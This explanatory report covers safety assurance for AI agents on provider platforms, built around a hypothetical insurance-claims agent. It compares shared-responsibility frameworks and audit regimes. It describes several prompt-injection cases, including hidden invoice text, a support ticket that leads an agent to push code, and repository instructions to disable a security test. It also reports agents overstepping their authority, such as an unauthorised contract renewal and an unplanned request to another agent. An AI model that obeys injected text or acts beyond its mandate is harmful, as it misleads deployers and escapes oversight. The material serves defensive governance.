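# Inherited and independent safety assurance for AI agents on a provider's platform

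## The parts of a hosted agent and what the deployer takes on trust

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. For example, it can read receipts and file an expense report rather than just explain how to file one. Many firms rent much of this system from a platform provider, the company that runs the infrastructure and services on which the agent operates. The model provider, the company that trains the model, may be a different company. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs the platform for *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, provides the models. The deployer is the firm that uses the agent for its own purposes.

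A deployer that rents a hosted agent relies on the provider's safeguards (controls meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a content filter or a permission limit), tests and audits. Inherited assurance is confidence that comes from these. Independent assurance is confidence based on evidence that the provider neither produced nor controlled. A deployer can have plenty of inherited assurance and almost no independent assurance.

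A hypothetical insurer runs an agent that reads 2,000 claims a day, looks up each claimant's policy and pays claims up to a fixed limit of $500 without human approval. Larger claims go to a human handler. Claims are risky for an agent to read because strangers write them. Every claim counts as untrusted content under the definition in *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), which covers anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, including third-party documents. Clinton is deputy security chief at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

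### Two ways to host an agent

A model on its own only produces text, some of which is requests to use tools. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, context and tools, carries out its tool calls, adds the results to the context and calls the model again until the task ends. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, argues that the harness is part of what makes an agent capable, and cites a benchmark in which different harnesses got different results on the same tasks.

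So it matters who runs the harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, uses this to distinguish two kinds of agent. An enterprise-managed agent runs on infrastructure the enterprise controls. The enterprise manages the runtime, credentials and access controls, and a remote provider only runs the model on the data the enterprise sends. With a platform-managed agent, the provider also operates the harness. Anthropic sells both arrangements. Its *Claude Managed Agents overview* compares direct model access, for customers who write their own loop, with a ready-made harness on managed infrastructure.

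If the insurer runs the harness, its engineers can record the exact prompt before it leaves the company's systems and add their own checks between any two steps. If the platform runs the harness, they can only submit a claim and receive events.

Many deployments fall in between. AWS sells a runtime that supplies isolation, scaling and sessions while the customer writes the agent's logic. It also sells a managed harness that the customer only configures. Where the agent runs code is a separate choice. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Architecture* gives three options for an agent whose harness OpenAI runs: no computing environment, one that OpenAI hosts, or one on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI can therefore run the agent's control loop while the agent's commands run on a machine in the insurer's server room. OpenAI cautions that in such cases, a connector that the customer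 manages remains the customer's to manage even when a remote agent makes the request.

The insurer in the example has chosen the arrangement that requires the most trust, in which the platform runs both the harness and the computing environment.

### One claim through the system

On 10 March a policyholder claims $380 for a laptop damaged by a leaking pipe and attaches a repair shop's invoice. The insurer's application passes the claim to the platform, which opens a session for it.

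The harness sends the model the claim and the insurer's instructions. The model provider trains and runs the model. The insurer chooses the model by name and can see its inputs and outputs but not its training, and what the insurer learns from using one model may not hold for the next. In November 2025, Clinton and his colleagues switched an agent that helps with security incidents from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause and, before any human had joined, asked a second agent over Slack to write a fix. It had never done this before, and nobody had planned for it. A human reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm followed.

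The harness is hard to inspect even when its code is public. OpenAI publishes the code of its harness, so the insurer's engineers can read how it coordinates model calls, tools and context. But OpenAI controls the running copy and, according to its *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), keeps improving it alongside its models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company's engineers fixed the interfaces so that they could replace whatever runs behind them, and gives an example of why a harness needs replacing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to finish tasks prematurely as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so Anthropic made a harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets served no purpose. A customer who sees only the interface may never learn of such a change.

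Harnesses also shorten long sessions by replacing earlier material with a summary. If the summary omits a line of the claim, the model continues without it. According to Liu, harnesses differ in ways that outsiders cannot see, including how visible these summaries are and how many permission checks each tool call goes through.

The insurer has a much better view of the agent's tools, which are a policy lookup and a payment function. The lookup is a server that gives access to the insurer's own policy records, and the harness calls it directly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The payment function is the insurer's own code. On OpenAI's platform, for instance, the harness sends a request for such a function, and the customer's code runs it and returns the result. Every lookup and payment therefore leaves a trace on the insurer's machines.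 The $500 limit also belongs in the payment function, since OpenAI advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. However, the limit applies only to individual payments, so at 2,000 claims a day, a fault that affected every claim could pay out up to $1 million in a day without exceeding it.

The lookup server requires a credential, which the insurer has stored in the platform's vault. Such vaults keep credentials away from code that the model writes. In Anthropic's earlier design, that code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain them. Anthropic moved the credentials outside the container, and a proxy now fetches them when a tool call needs them. OpenAI does something similar for code in the environments it hosts. The code receives only a placeholder, and a proxy puts the real secret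 into requests to approved hosts. The insurer decides how much its credential permits, but it has to trust the proxy. Deleting the stored copy from OpenAI's vault neither revokes the original credential nor stops a running session, so in an emergency the insurer would have to revoke the credential at its own policy system and cancel the session separately.

To read the invoice, the agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing space where it can open files and run code. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview*, a sandbox on that platform starts with no access to outside systems, networks or credentials, and the customer has to configure any access it needs. The insurer knows what access it has granted, but it cannot inspect how its sandbox is separated from those of other customers, so it depends on the provider's description or an audit report for that.

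A safety filter may judge the claim or the proposed payment before any money is paid. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic trains its model to recognise attacks and monitors live traffic to block real ones. Anthropic's programming interface also has an automatic permission policy, under which the server marks each tool call "allow", "ask" or "deny" and includes this verdict in the event that the customer receives. The insurer can count these verdicts but cannot tell from them how often the filter is wrong about insurance claims, because a bad claim that the filter let through carries the same "allow" as a good one. OpenAI classes a reviewing model as an advisory check and warns against relying on it alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

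The log that remains after an agent runs can be detailed. The viewer described in Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* shows the model's thinking, each tool call with its inputs and result, and every raw event in the order the server sent it. Logs can also be incomplete. Customers of OpenAI's platform can follow events live and export traces, but OpenAI's *Observability and usage* warns that the record does not show whether the platform cut a command's output short, and that token counts may be missing. Clinton acknowledged in July 2026 that activity in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant for office work, did not reach the company's formal audit logs, though customers could collect it through a separate stream.

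Anthropic keeps the transcripts of managed agents on its own servers until the customer deletes them, even when the customer provides the sandbox. For that reason, it does not currently offer the service under a zero-retention arrangement or under the agreement that HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, requires for patient data. This would be a problem for a health insurer in the United States, though perhaps not for a property insurer.

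In all these cases the provider's systems write the record that the insurer reads. If the harness failed to log a payment request, the insurer would have to find out from somewhere else, such as its own payment ledger.

### A wrong payment with every part in order

The insurer does not owe the $380 on the laptop claim because the pipe leaked on 1 March and the policy began on 3 March.

The agent pays it anyway, and every part works as specified. The lookup returns the policy's current status, "active", and confirms cover for water damage. It does not return the start date, which nobody requested. The model compares the damage with the cover, finds that the invoice supports the amount and requests a payment. The harness relays the request. The credential is valid, the sandbox is sealed, and the filter finds no attack because there is none. The payment function checks that $380 is below $500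 and pays, and the log records every step accurately.

The fault lies in how the parts fit together. The lookup returns information about today, but the decision depends on the situation on 1 March. Testing each part against its own specification would not find this fault, although with hindsight it is fair to blame the lookup's specification.

In a similar case from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be permissible, but the organisation never authorised a new contract. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for anything beyond it. That would stop the renewal but not the laptop payment, because paying small water-damage claims is the agent's task.

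The case also shows why security and safety need to be distinguished. Security means keeping attackers out, while safety means that the agent does not cause harm, with or without an attacker. The laptop payment is a safety failure with no breach of security. The same $380 could also be lost through prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a document, message or tool result as an instruction. If hidden text in the invoice told the agent to approve the claim and the agent did so, both security and safety would fail. Anthropic draws much the same distinction between an agent that misreads what its user wants and one that an attacker has tricked, and OpenAI asks what limits the damage if the agent is "mistaken or manipulated".

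After the event, an agent's own mistake can be hard to tell from an attack. Clinton calls an agent that has drifted from its owner's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack". That overstates the insurer's difficulty, since it could check the invoice for hidden text, but the ledger entry would be the same in both cases. The distinction matters more when the insurer weighs the provider's evidence. A vault, a sealed sandbox and an injection filter defend against attackers, so proof that all three work would give the insurer no information about policies that began two days too late.

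### Degrees of independence

A test for such failures is rarely entirely the provider's own or entirely independent of the provider. Four things can vary separately: who pays for the test, who runs it, whose data and tools it uses, and whose logs the tester reads. Here are some checks the insurer might rely on.

| Check | Who pays | Who runs it | Data and tools | Logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
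| The provider attacks its own demonstration agent | Provider | Provider | Provider's | Provider's |
| A laboratory does the same under contract to the provider | Provider | Laboratory | Provider's | Provider's |
| The insurer replays old claims on the platform | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer's | Provider's |
| The insurer's auditors compare paid claims with policy contracts and bank statements | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer's | Insurer's and its bank's |

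Only the auditors' comparison fully meets the definition of independent assurance. The replay comes close, but the insurer would still be reading a record that the provider's systems wrote.

If Anthropic is right, most published evidence belongs near the top of the table. In April 2026 it wrote that companies test their own agent systems by their own methods, and that "none are independently verified". The remark concerns two properties, resistance to prompt injection and how reliably an agent reports that it is unsure, and it is one company's description of a whole industry. Still, a provider has little to gain from saying this. Anthropic also has outside specialists attack its systems, but those systems don't include the insurer's lookup or payment function.

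The kind of independence that matters depends on the failure. For the laptop claim, it hardly matters who pays the checker. An auditor with no ties to the provider would see "active" in the same lookup and approve the payment, while a junior clerk with the signed contract would catch the error. To catch a payment request that the harness never logged, the clerk would need the bank statement. Who pays matters more for which tests are run and whether anyone publishes a bad result.

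More independence does not always mean better evidence. A provider that monitors traffic from all its customers can learn of an attack before it reaches the insurer, and it can inspect the boundaries of its own sandbox from the inside. The insurer can do neither, but it has the signed contract and the date the pipe leaked.

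## How published models divide responsibility for an agent

Shared responsibility, a stated division of safety and security duties between a provider and its customer, comes from cloud computing. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies this division to the company's agent platform. AWS is responsible for the infrastructure that runs its services, which it calls security "of" the cloud, while the customer is responsible for how it uses those services, called security "in" the cloud. The customer's share depends on which service it rents.

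A firm that rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service) is responsible for almost everything that runs on them. On a managed platform (platform as a service), it is responsible for the applications it builds, and with finished software (software as a service), mainly for who uses the product and with what data. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, gives the example of a firm that copies data from AWS to Salesforce. Each provider is responsible for its own infrastructure while it holds the data, and the firm is responsible for the decision to copy it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), early adopters often mistakenly believed that AWS would protect whatever they stored there.

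The rule works well when the customer's own staff or a program with fixed steps decides to copy the data. An agent's decision comes from a model that one company trained. Another company may run the harness, and a stranger may have written text that the model read before deciding. The resulting request is authenticated, because it carries a valid credential, and authorised, because that credential permits the action. The action can still be wrong, like the $380 payment for the laptop. SiliconANGLE calls such an action "authorized but not appropriate". The model's developer can't tell whether an action is appropriate either. As TecnoAndroid points out, an agent that deletes files from Google Drive may be doing damage or routine tidying, and which it is depends on the business. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its credentials allow.

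SiliconANGLE also distinguishes between responsibility, accountability and liability, which people often use interchangeably. Responsibility means performing a control or task, accountability means having to answer for the result, and liability is the legal and contractual question of who bears the cost. For example, the platform could be responsible for running a filter while the insurer is accountable for a payment the filter let through.

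### Six ways to draw the line

Microsoft's model follows the cloud rule most closely. It divides responsibility across three layers: the AI platform, which runs the AI model; the application, which connects the AI model to users and data; and usage, which covers how people use the application. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for securing it, though a provider can let the customer configure some controls. Microsoft advises firms to start with finished products, such as its Copilot assistants, because these leave firms the least to design and secure.

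Microsoft's written description covers plugins and data connectors but not agents. TecnoAndroid reports that the accompanying matrix makes the customer responsible for actions in all three kinds of service. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, describes a similar arrangement for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. The platform supplies monitoring, policy enforcement and audit records, while the customer configures them, defines what its agents may do and is responsible for the outcomes. SoftwareOne finds this reasonable but warns customers against treating it as settled.

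Under AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, AWS is responsible for the network infrastructure, the availability of the service, operating-system patches, and the isolation of each session in its own small virtual machine. The customer's responsibilities include the agent's code, its permissions, the commands it runs, matching sessions to users, and preventing prompt injection.

A customer that switches from writing the agent's loop to using AWS's managed harness sheds few of these duties, although under the cloud rule it should shed some. AWS maintains the harness's code and checks the structure of incoming requests. For example, the harness rejects requests to trigger a tool directly instead of through the model, a check that customers without the managed harness have to write themselves. But according to AWS's *Security and access controls*, the harness does not screen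 content, inspect the meaning of prompts or constrain the agent's behaviour. The customer remains fully responsible for preventing prompt injection.

AWS sells filters that a customer can place in a gateway in front of the agent. AWS warns that the filters protect only traffic that passes through the gateway, and that the customer has to close any direct route to the agent.

OpenAI states most bluntly that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome", even when a provider runs the harness. In that case, responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers separate "often shifts" to the provider, so the insurer has to find out whether it has shifted in its own case. The enterprise still decides who may start the agent, what data it can reach, how much authority it has and when a person must approve. A platform that stores credentials must protect them and enforce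 the access they give, and the enterprise must limit that access and check that the limits work.

Anthropic describes an agent as a model, a harness, tools and an environment, but does not assign responsibility for each part to a particular party. It argues that weakness in one part can undo strength in another, as when an attacker exploits a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool. Defence against prompt injection therefore depends on "choices made by every party involved". Anthropic asks customers to think carefully about the tools, permissions and environments they give an agent, but it does not say who is responsible if several parties each make slightly poor choices.

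Anthropic also uses "harness" more broadly than OpenAI does, to include the agent's instructions and guardrails, such as a rule to flag expenses over a hundred dollars. By that definition, the insurer writes part of the harness that its provider runs. A contract that made the provider responsible for "the harness" would need to define the term.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, puts one party above all the others. It starts from the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue that divides ownership of controls among five roles: cloud service providers, model providers, orchestration providers, application providers and AI customers. The Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) maps these assignments onto the ten-layer architecture set out in its *AI Agents* (2026), which runs from infrastructure through the agent's execution to governance.

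The model then adds an Agent Owner, which bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". An owner can pay others to operate controls but remains accountable for what the agent does. The model also defines chains of accountability for agents that delegate work to sub-agents. For the claims agent, the owner would presumably be the insurer, which gave the agent its task and set the $500 limit.

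The most detailed division is in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS. The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform and model. It splits the platform provider's role between an infrastructure provider and an agentic provider, which supplies the software that coordinates the agent's planning and tool use. In the insurer's case, one company fills both roles. The framework's tables mark each party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved. For identity and access, the deploying organisation is accountable, the infrastructure provider is responsible, and the agentic provider and the application's developer are supporting.

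CoSAI illustrates the method with a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The infrastructure provider is responsible for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data and maintaining response procedures. The aim is to list the failed controls and the party that must repair each one, rather than argue about fault.

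### Where the models disagree

| Model | Agent identity | Tool permissions | Prompt injection | Harmful actions | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Whoever manages usage | Whoever builds the application | Platform filters inputs; application builder inspects plugin traffic | Customer | A stage with no named owner |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Control by control, among five roles | Control by control | Control by control | Agent Owner | Control by control |
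| CoSAI | Deploying organisation accountable, infrastructure provider responsible | Agentic provider "primary", developer "supporting" | Four parties, each for its own layer | Depends on the agent's autonomy | Deploying organisation keeps procedures; each layer's owner repairs its controls |
| OpenAI | Platform protects stored credentials; enterprise limits them | Enterprise | Enterprise checks that injected text cannot authorise sensitive actions | Deployer | Enterprise, with means that the platform supplies |
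| AWS | Customer, with AWS's identity tools | Customer | Customer | Customer | In neither list |
| Anthropic | No named owner | Customer | Every party | No named owner | Not covered |

The published models differ most on prompt injection. Under AWS's lists, preventing hidden text in a repair invoice from tricking the claims agent would be entirely the insurer's duty, while CoSAI would divide that duty among the parties at four layers. The insurer's duties would therefore depend on which document its contract followed.

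The table includes three companies that sell cloud or agent platforms and say who is answerable for harmful actions, and all three name the customer. They have a commercial interest in that answer, but there is also a sound reason for it, since only the customer knows what its business intended.

TecnoAndroid compared five of these models, leaving out OpenAI's, and found that only two assign ownership of the agent's identity, and they do so differently. It found no agreement on who is responsible for the agent's behaviour.

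The published models give incident response the least attention. OpenAI goes furthest, asking each enterprise to document who responds, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent resumes, and to hold drills before giving agents broad autonomy. SiliconANGLE describes a problem that such plans can miss. After an agent has changed records, triggered payments and written to customers, restoring a database does not show which actions were valid, and reversing all of them could destroy legitimate work. The platform could stop the claims agent, but the insurer's staff would have to decide which payments to recover.

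### CoSAI's rule of one accountable party

CoSAI calls for "exactly one accountable party per activity", so that duties do not overlap. Yet it assigns safety controls around tool execution to both the agentic provider, as a "primary" responsibility, and the application developer, as a "supporting" one. This fits the rule if "primary" means accountable and "supporting" means helping.

This reading is harder to reconcile with the appendix, which makes the application developer accountable for plugins, data connections and application safety systems and gives the agentic provider only a supporting role. The insurer's payment function is plausibly both a tool that the agent executes and a connection that the developer built. If so, the platform would be responsible for a mistaken payment under one part of the framework and the insurer would be responsible under another.

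The rule could still work if activities were divided more finely, so that each had a single owner. In the appendix, agentic providers build the permission framework, developers set access boundaries, and organisations define business rules and monitor tool use. However, the finer the division, the less it helps when a payment goes wrong because of how several activities combined.

The framework also makes an explicit exception to its rule. On a managed platform, it lists accountability as "shared" between customer and provider for documents that an application retrieves and adds to the model's context. This exception is awkward because such documents are a common route for prompt injection.

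A larger exception depends on the agent's autonomy, which CoSAI grades from L0 to L5 on a scale adapted from one for automated driving. The appendix confirms TecnoAndroid's report that CoSAI shares accountability at the highest levels. At L0 and L1, where people initiate every action, the user or organisation is accountable. At L2 and L3, where people approve plans or supervise the work, the application developer is accountable. At L4 and L5, where people handle only exceptions or review the work afterwards, the agentic provider has "shared accountability" with the developer for the agent's behaviour.

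The claims agent is at L4 on CoSAI's scale, since it pays small claims alone and passes larger ones to a person. The insurer built the application, so it and the platform would share accountability for the laptop payment. Under OpenAI's guide, the insurer alone would be accountable. If the insurer required a person to approve every payment, the agent would drop to L2 on CoSAI's scale and the platform would no longer share accountability, even though the insurer had made the system safer.

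The platform's share of responsibility may give customers little protection without a contract. CoSAI leaves penalties and liability to regulation and contracts, and at L5 it tells organisations to demand accountability clauses from agentic providers. A customer that relied on the published framework alone would have a good argument that the platform was responsible, but no agreed remedy.

### A support ticket that changes a repository

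TecnoAndroid uses an example to show how little each company involved can see of an incident with an agent. A software firm uses a coding agent to handle support tickets, and an outsider submits a ticket containing instructions for the agent. The agent fetches the ticket through an MCP server, mistakes the instructions for part of its task and uses a developer's access token to send a change to the firm's code repository on GitHub.

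The harness has the most information, because it handles the developer's request, the ticket and the proposed change, so it can detect that the change came from the ticket. According to TecnoAndroid, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyses tool results before the model reads them, and in automatic mode a classifier blocks actions that hostile content seems to drive. OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub have similar safeguards. But the exchange does not show whether the firm wants the change. Coding agents have "no understanding of your organization's risk", according to AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, and one agent can propose dozens of changes in an afternoon.

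The MCP server receives a token and a request for a ticket, but no information about what the agent does next. TecnoAndroid reports that the MCP specification leaves validation to the client, meaning the software that calls the server. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Atlassian, which makes ticket-tracking software, describes connecting an MCP client to its products as the customer's choice.

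To GitHub, the malicious change looks like code sent by a developer with a valid token. GitHub accepts it unless the firm has protected the repository's main branch. By default, that protection does not apply to administrators, so if the developer is an administrator, the change can go directly into the main branch.

Here is whom each model would hold answerable, as far as its terms reach:

- Microsoft's layers would make whoever built the coding application responsible for inspecting what passes between the model and its connectors. On TecnoAndroid's reading of the matrix, the software firm would answer for the change itself.
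- AWS's lists would give the firm the permissions, the input checks and the prevention of prompt injection, if the agent ran on AgentCore.
- OpenAI would hold the firm responsible for the outcome as the deployer.
- The Cloud Security Alliance would look to the Agent Owner, presumably the firm again.
- Anthropic would find a role for everyone who configured the model, harness, tools or environment, without ranking them.
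- CoSAI would assign the failed controls layer by layer. Accountability for the agent's behaviour would depend on its settings: with the application developer if a person approved the change, and shared with the agentic provider if the agent acted alone.

Giving the agent its own identity would help investigators tell its work from the developer's, but only if that identity stayed attached to the agent's actions throughout. Microsoft gives agents their own identities in Entra, its identity service. However, TecnoAndroid reports that when an agent acts on a user's behalf, the system attributes risky activity to the user, and access rules aimed at the agent do not cover those requests. The record could therefore still attribute a change to a developer who did not write it.

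OpenAI discusses a similar attack, in which a repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. OpenAI would let the agent propose a change but not merge it, and have the repository's rules block unsafe changes. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the change does not reach production. The same arrangement would contain the support-ticket attack, but the firm would have to set it up using controls that GitHub supplies.

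### One owner or overlapping duties

The ticket case gives some support to naming a single accountable owner. Three companies handled the request, and each could say that its part worked as designed. CoSAI describes the usual result as a cycle in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model. An owner named in advance can act without waiting for that argument to end. The agent's credential is a natural means of control for that owner. As TecnoAndroid observes, only the identity the agent uses passes through the harness, the tool server and the code host, so it is the one point at which a single party can set the agent's scope and expiry date and revoke its access.

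However, the owner may have to answer for things it can neither see nor change. The insurer cannot inspect its provider's running harness, and the software firm cannot retrain the model. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes a related problem for human reviewers. It calls for humans to decide on high-consequence operations such as financial transactions, but warns that too many approval requests make approval a reflex and shift liability to reviewers "who have been placed in a position to fail". A deployer that accepts accountability for every action without the means to check the platform is in much the same position.

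Making one party solely responsible could also weaken the other defences. If only the software firm were responsible for prompt injection, the harness's maker would have less reason to scan tickets, although it has the best view of them. Overlap is useful here because a repository rule can still block the change if the harness misses the injected instruction.

Separating accountability for an outcome from responsibility for a control resolves much of the dispute. One party can be accountable for the repository while several parties run safeguards, each of which would have stopped the change. CoSAI's rule makes sense for outcomes, but if it were applied to controls, its stated purpose of preventing overlaps would exclude the layered defence in CoSAI's own chatbot example.

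SiliconANGLE comes close to this position. It proposes that the vendor own the integrity of its platform, that the customer own the business intent, and that they share duties such as preserving evidence and coordinating containment under an agreed process. It also calls for a named owner for every handoff between parties. CoSAI's division into components can easily miss these handoffs. The laptop payment went wrong at one, between the policy lookup and the decision to pay. To prevent a repeat, the insurer would need to make someone responsible for ensuring that the lookup returns everything the decision requires.

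## How a provider's audits and certificates reach its customers

Assigning responsibility for a control does not show that anyone operates it. If the insurer asks its platform for evidence, it usually receives documents that auditors, the platform or the model provider wrote for all customers. None of those writers has seen the claims agent, so the insurer has to work out which findings apply to its system.

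### Inheriting a control

The US government had rules for this before AI agents existed, because many federal systems run on shared infrastructure. According to *control inheritance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a system inherits a control that protects it when other people, inside or outside the organisation, develop, implement, assess, authorise and monitor that control.

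NIST sorts controls into common, system-specific and hybrid. NIST's *common control* defines a common control as one that several systems inherit. A system-specific control protects one system, and that system's owner implements it. A hybrid control is partly inherited and partly supplied by the system's owner. For the claims agent, the locks on the data centre's doors are a common control, and the $500 limit in the payment function is system-specific. Session isolation is hybrid because the platform keeps sessions apart but the insurer decides what goes into each one.

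FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, divides responsibility for security controls between the cloud provider and the agency. The provider describes its controls in a security plan. If customers can inherit a control in full, the provider has to meet the federal requirements for it, and an outside assessor has to validate that customers can inherit it. If they can inherit it only in a particular use case, the provider has to describe that case. For a shared control, the provider documents both its own duties and the customer's, and the assessor tests the provider's part. The agency, as the customer, implements, documents and tests the controls it is responsible for.

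A customer responsibility matrix summarises the result. One example is a spreadsheet from cloud.gov, a hosting platform that the US government runs for its agencies. According to *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021), the spreadsheet lists each control for low- and moderate-impact systems, shows whether cloud.gov, the customer or both handle it, and includes advice on which controls customers can inherit fully or partially.

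NIST's *OSCAL Leveraged Authorizations*, a presentation about a machine-readable format for security plans, recommends that customers read the provider's plan instead of a matrix. The matrix is for customers who don't have access to the plan.

Customers cannot inherit everything from a provider. FedRAMP's template for an earlier edition of its controls excluded policies and procedures from inheritance, so a service built on another company's cloud could inherit that company's access controls but had to describe its own access policy.

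Shared controls are the most likely to fail unnoticed, because the assessor can approve the platform's half and the customer can approve its own without anyone testing the two together.

### Reading a SOC 2 report

A private insurer is more likely to receive a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, written under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report is not a certificate and has no pass mark, so the insurer can learn very little from a SOC 2 badge on a provider's website and should ask for the report.

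Suppose the insurer reads its platform's report on 10 March, the day the laptop claim arrives.

**Services in scope.** The system description in a SOC 2 report lists the services the auditor examined. It might include the sandbox and the credential vault but omit the managed harness because the provider launched it after agreeing the scope, so the report would contain no evidence about the harness. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the provider chooses whether to include availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes requests completely and accurately).

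**Type and period.** In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. If that period ended on 31 December, the report does not cover the ten weeks before the laptop claim. Providers often address such gaps with a "bridge letter", their own unaudited statement that nothing important has changed.

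**Subcontractors.** The platform may rent its servers from one company and its model from another. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractors' relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the auditor excludes those controls, and the report lists the ones the platform assumes the subcontractors have. If the report carves out both companies, an insurer using the platform needs evidence from each and has to check that it matches what the platform assumed.

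A Type II report lists the auditor's tests and their results. If the auditor samples 25 of the year's software changes and finds one that nobody approved, the report records an exception. The auditor can still give a clean opinion overall, so the insurer has to read the results as well as the opinion. An unapproved change to the harness would matter much more to the insurer than a late staff training record.

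**Complementary customer controls**, which accountants call complementary user entity controls, are things the customer must do for the provider's controls to work as the report assumes. They typically include removing access when staff leave, protecting credentials and choosing how long to keep data. The auditor does not check whether any particular customer does them. If the insurer hasn't done them, it can't rely on the auditor's conclusion about the provider's controls that depend on them.

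Even a careful reader depends on the provider's choices. Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged the reports' credibility. He also notes that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions.

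### Two controls, from the report to the claims agent

A control such as session isolation can pass an audit and still fail for a customer who assigns a session to the wrong user. For example, the platform's report might say that the platform creates a separate virtual machine for every session and destroys it when the session ends. The auditor might start two sessions, confirm that neither can read the other's files, and record no exception. The list of customer controls might have only one line about this, telling customers to assign each session to the right user.

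The insurer's application sends 50 claims through one session to save start-up time. The platform's isolation works as the auditor found, but the agent decides the last claim with documents from 49 other claimants in its context. One claimant's bank details could end up in another's file, and hidden text in one invoice could affect every later payment in the session.

The insurer therefore has to configure its application to open a new session for each claim. It also has to restrict the policy lookup, because even a perfectly isolated session could request the wrong person's policy. The insurer can prove that claims don't share sessions by matching claim numbers to session identifiers. If it handles 2,000 claims in a day, there should be at least 2,000 sessions, none containing two claims. To check the lookup restriction, a tester can request another claimant's policy from inside a session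 and confirm that the request is denied.

Log retention has a similar problem. A platform might keep session logs for ninety days and restrict who can delete them, and its auditor might retrieve sample logs from each month without difficulty. But an insurer that uses the platform may need a log two years later, when a policyholder disputes a payment. The insurer has to extend the retention period, if the platform allows that, or copy each log to its own storage before the ninety days are up. Either way, it has to prevent its own staff from deleting the logs early. The best proof that this works is to reconstruct the decision on a claim from the oldest month that the logs should cover.

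That only works if the logs contain the right information. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, responded in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. Its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends keeping inputs, outputs, retrieved content, tool calls and their results, the permissions used, and any human approvals. It warns against treating the model's displayed reasoning as the record, because that reasoning may not reflect the steps the model took. For the laptop claim, the tool results would show that the lookup returned "active" and no start date, while the displayed reasoning might contain only a plausible explanation of why the claim was valid.

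### What the AI certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited body first reviews the management system's documents and design, then evaluates how well it operates. The certificate lasts three years, with an annual surveillance audit. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe the standard as the closest existing regime to certifiability but note that it does not certify how any particular agent behaves. A platform could replace its harness every month and keep the certificate if it followed its process for approving the changes.

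Version 1.1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives for five roles. It provides no assurance about a company until someone assesses the company against it. The insurer is an AI customer under the matrix, and the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that AI customers do not rely solely on provider audits. At least once a year, someone independent of the people who manage the AI should assess how the customer uses and configures it.

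The guidelines put less emphasis on testing agents than on testing filters, though. For input and output filters, auditors look for regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, and for metrics of how well the filters work. For agents' security boundaries, they look for a usage policy, staff training, an approval process, monitoring and vendor documentation. The insurer could have all of these without anyone testing whether the claims agent can be made to cross a boundary.

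AIUC-1, the standard AIUC launched in 2025, requires tests of an agent. It has more than fifty controls in six domains, including security, reliability and accountability. External auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, the certificate lasts twelve months and requires technical testing at least every three months. In AIUC's example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, testers try to get the agent to take forbidden actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its scope.

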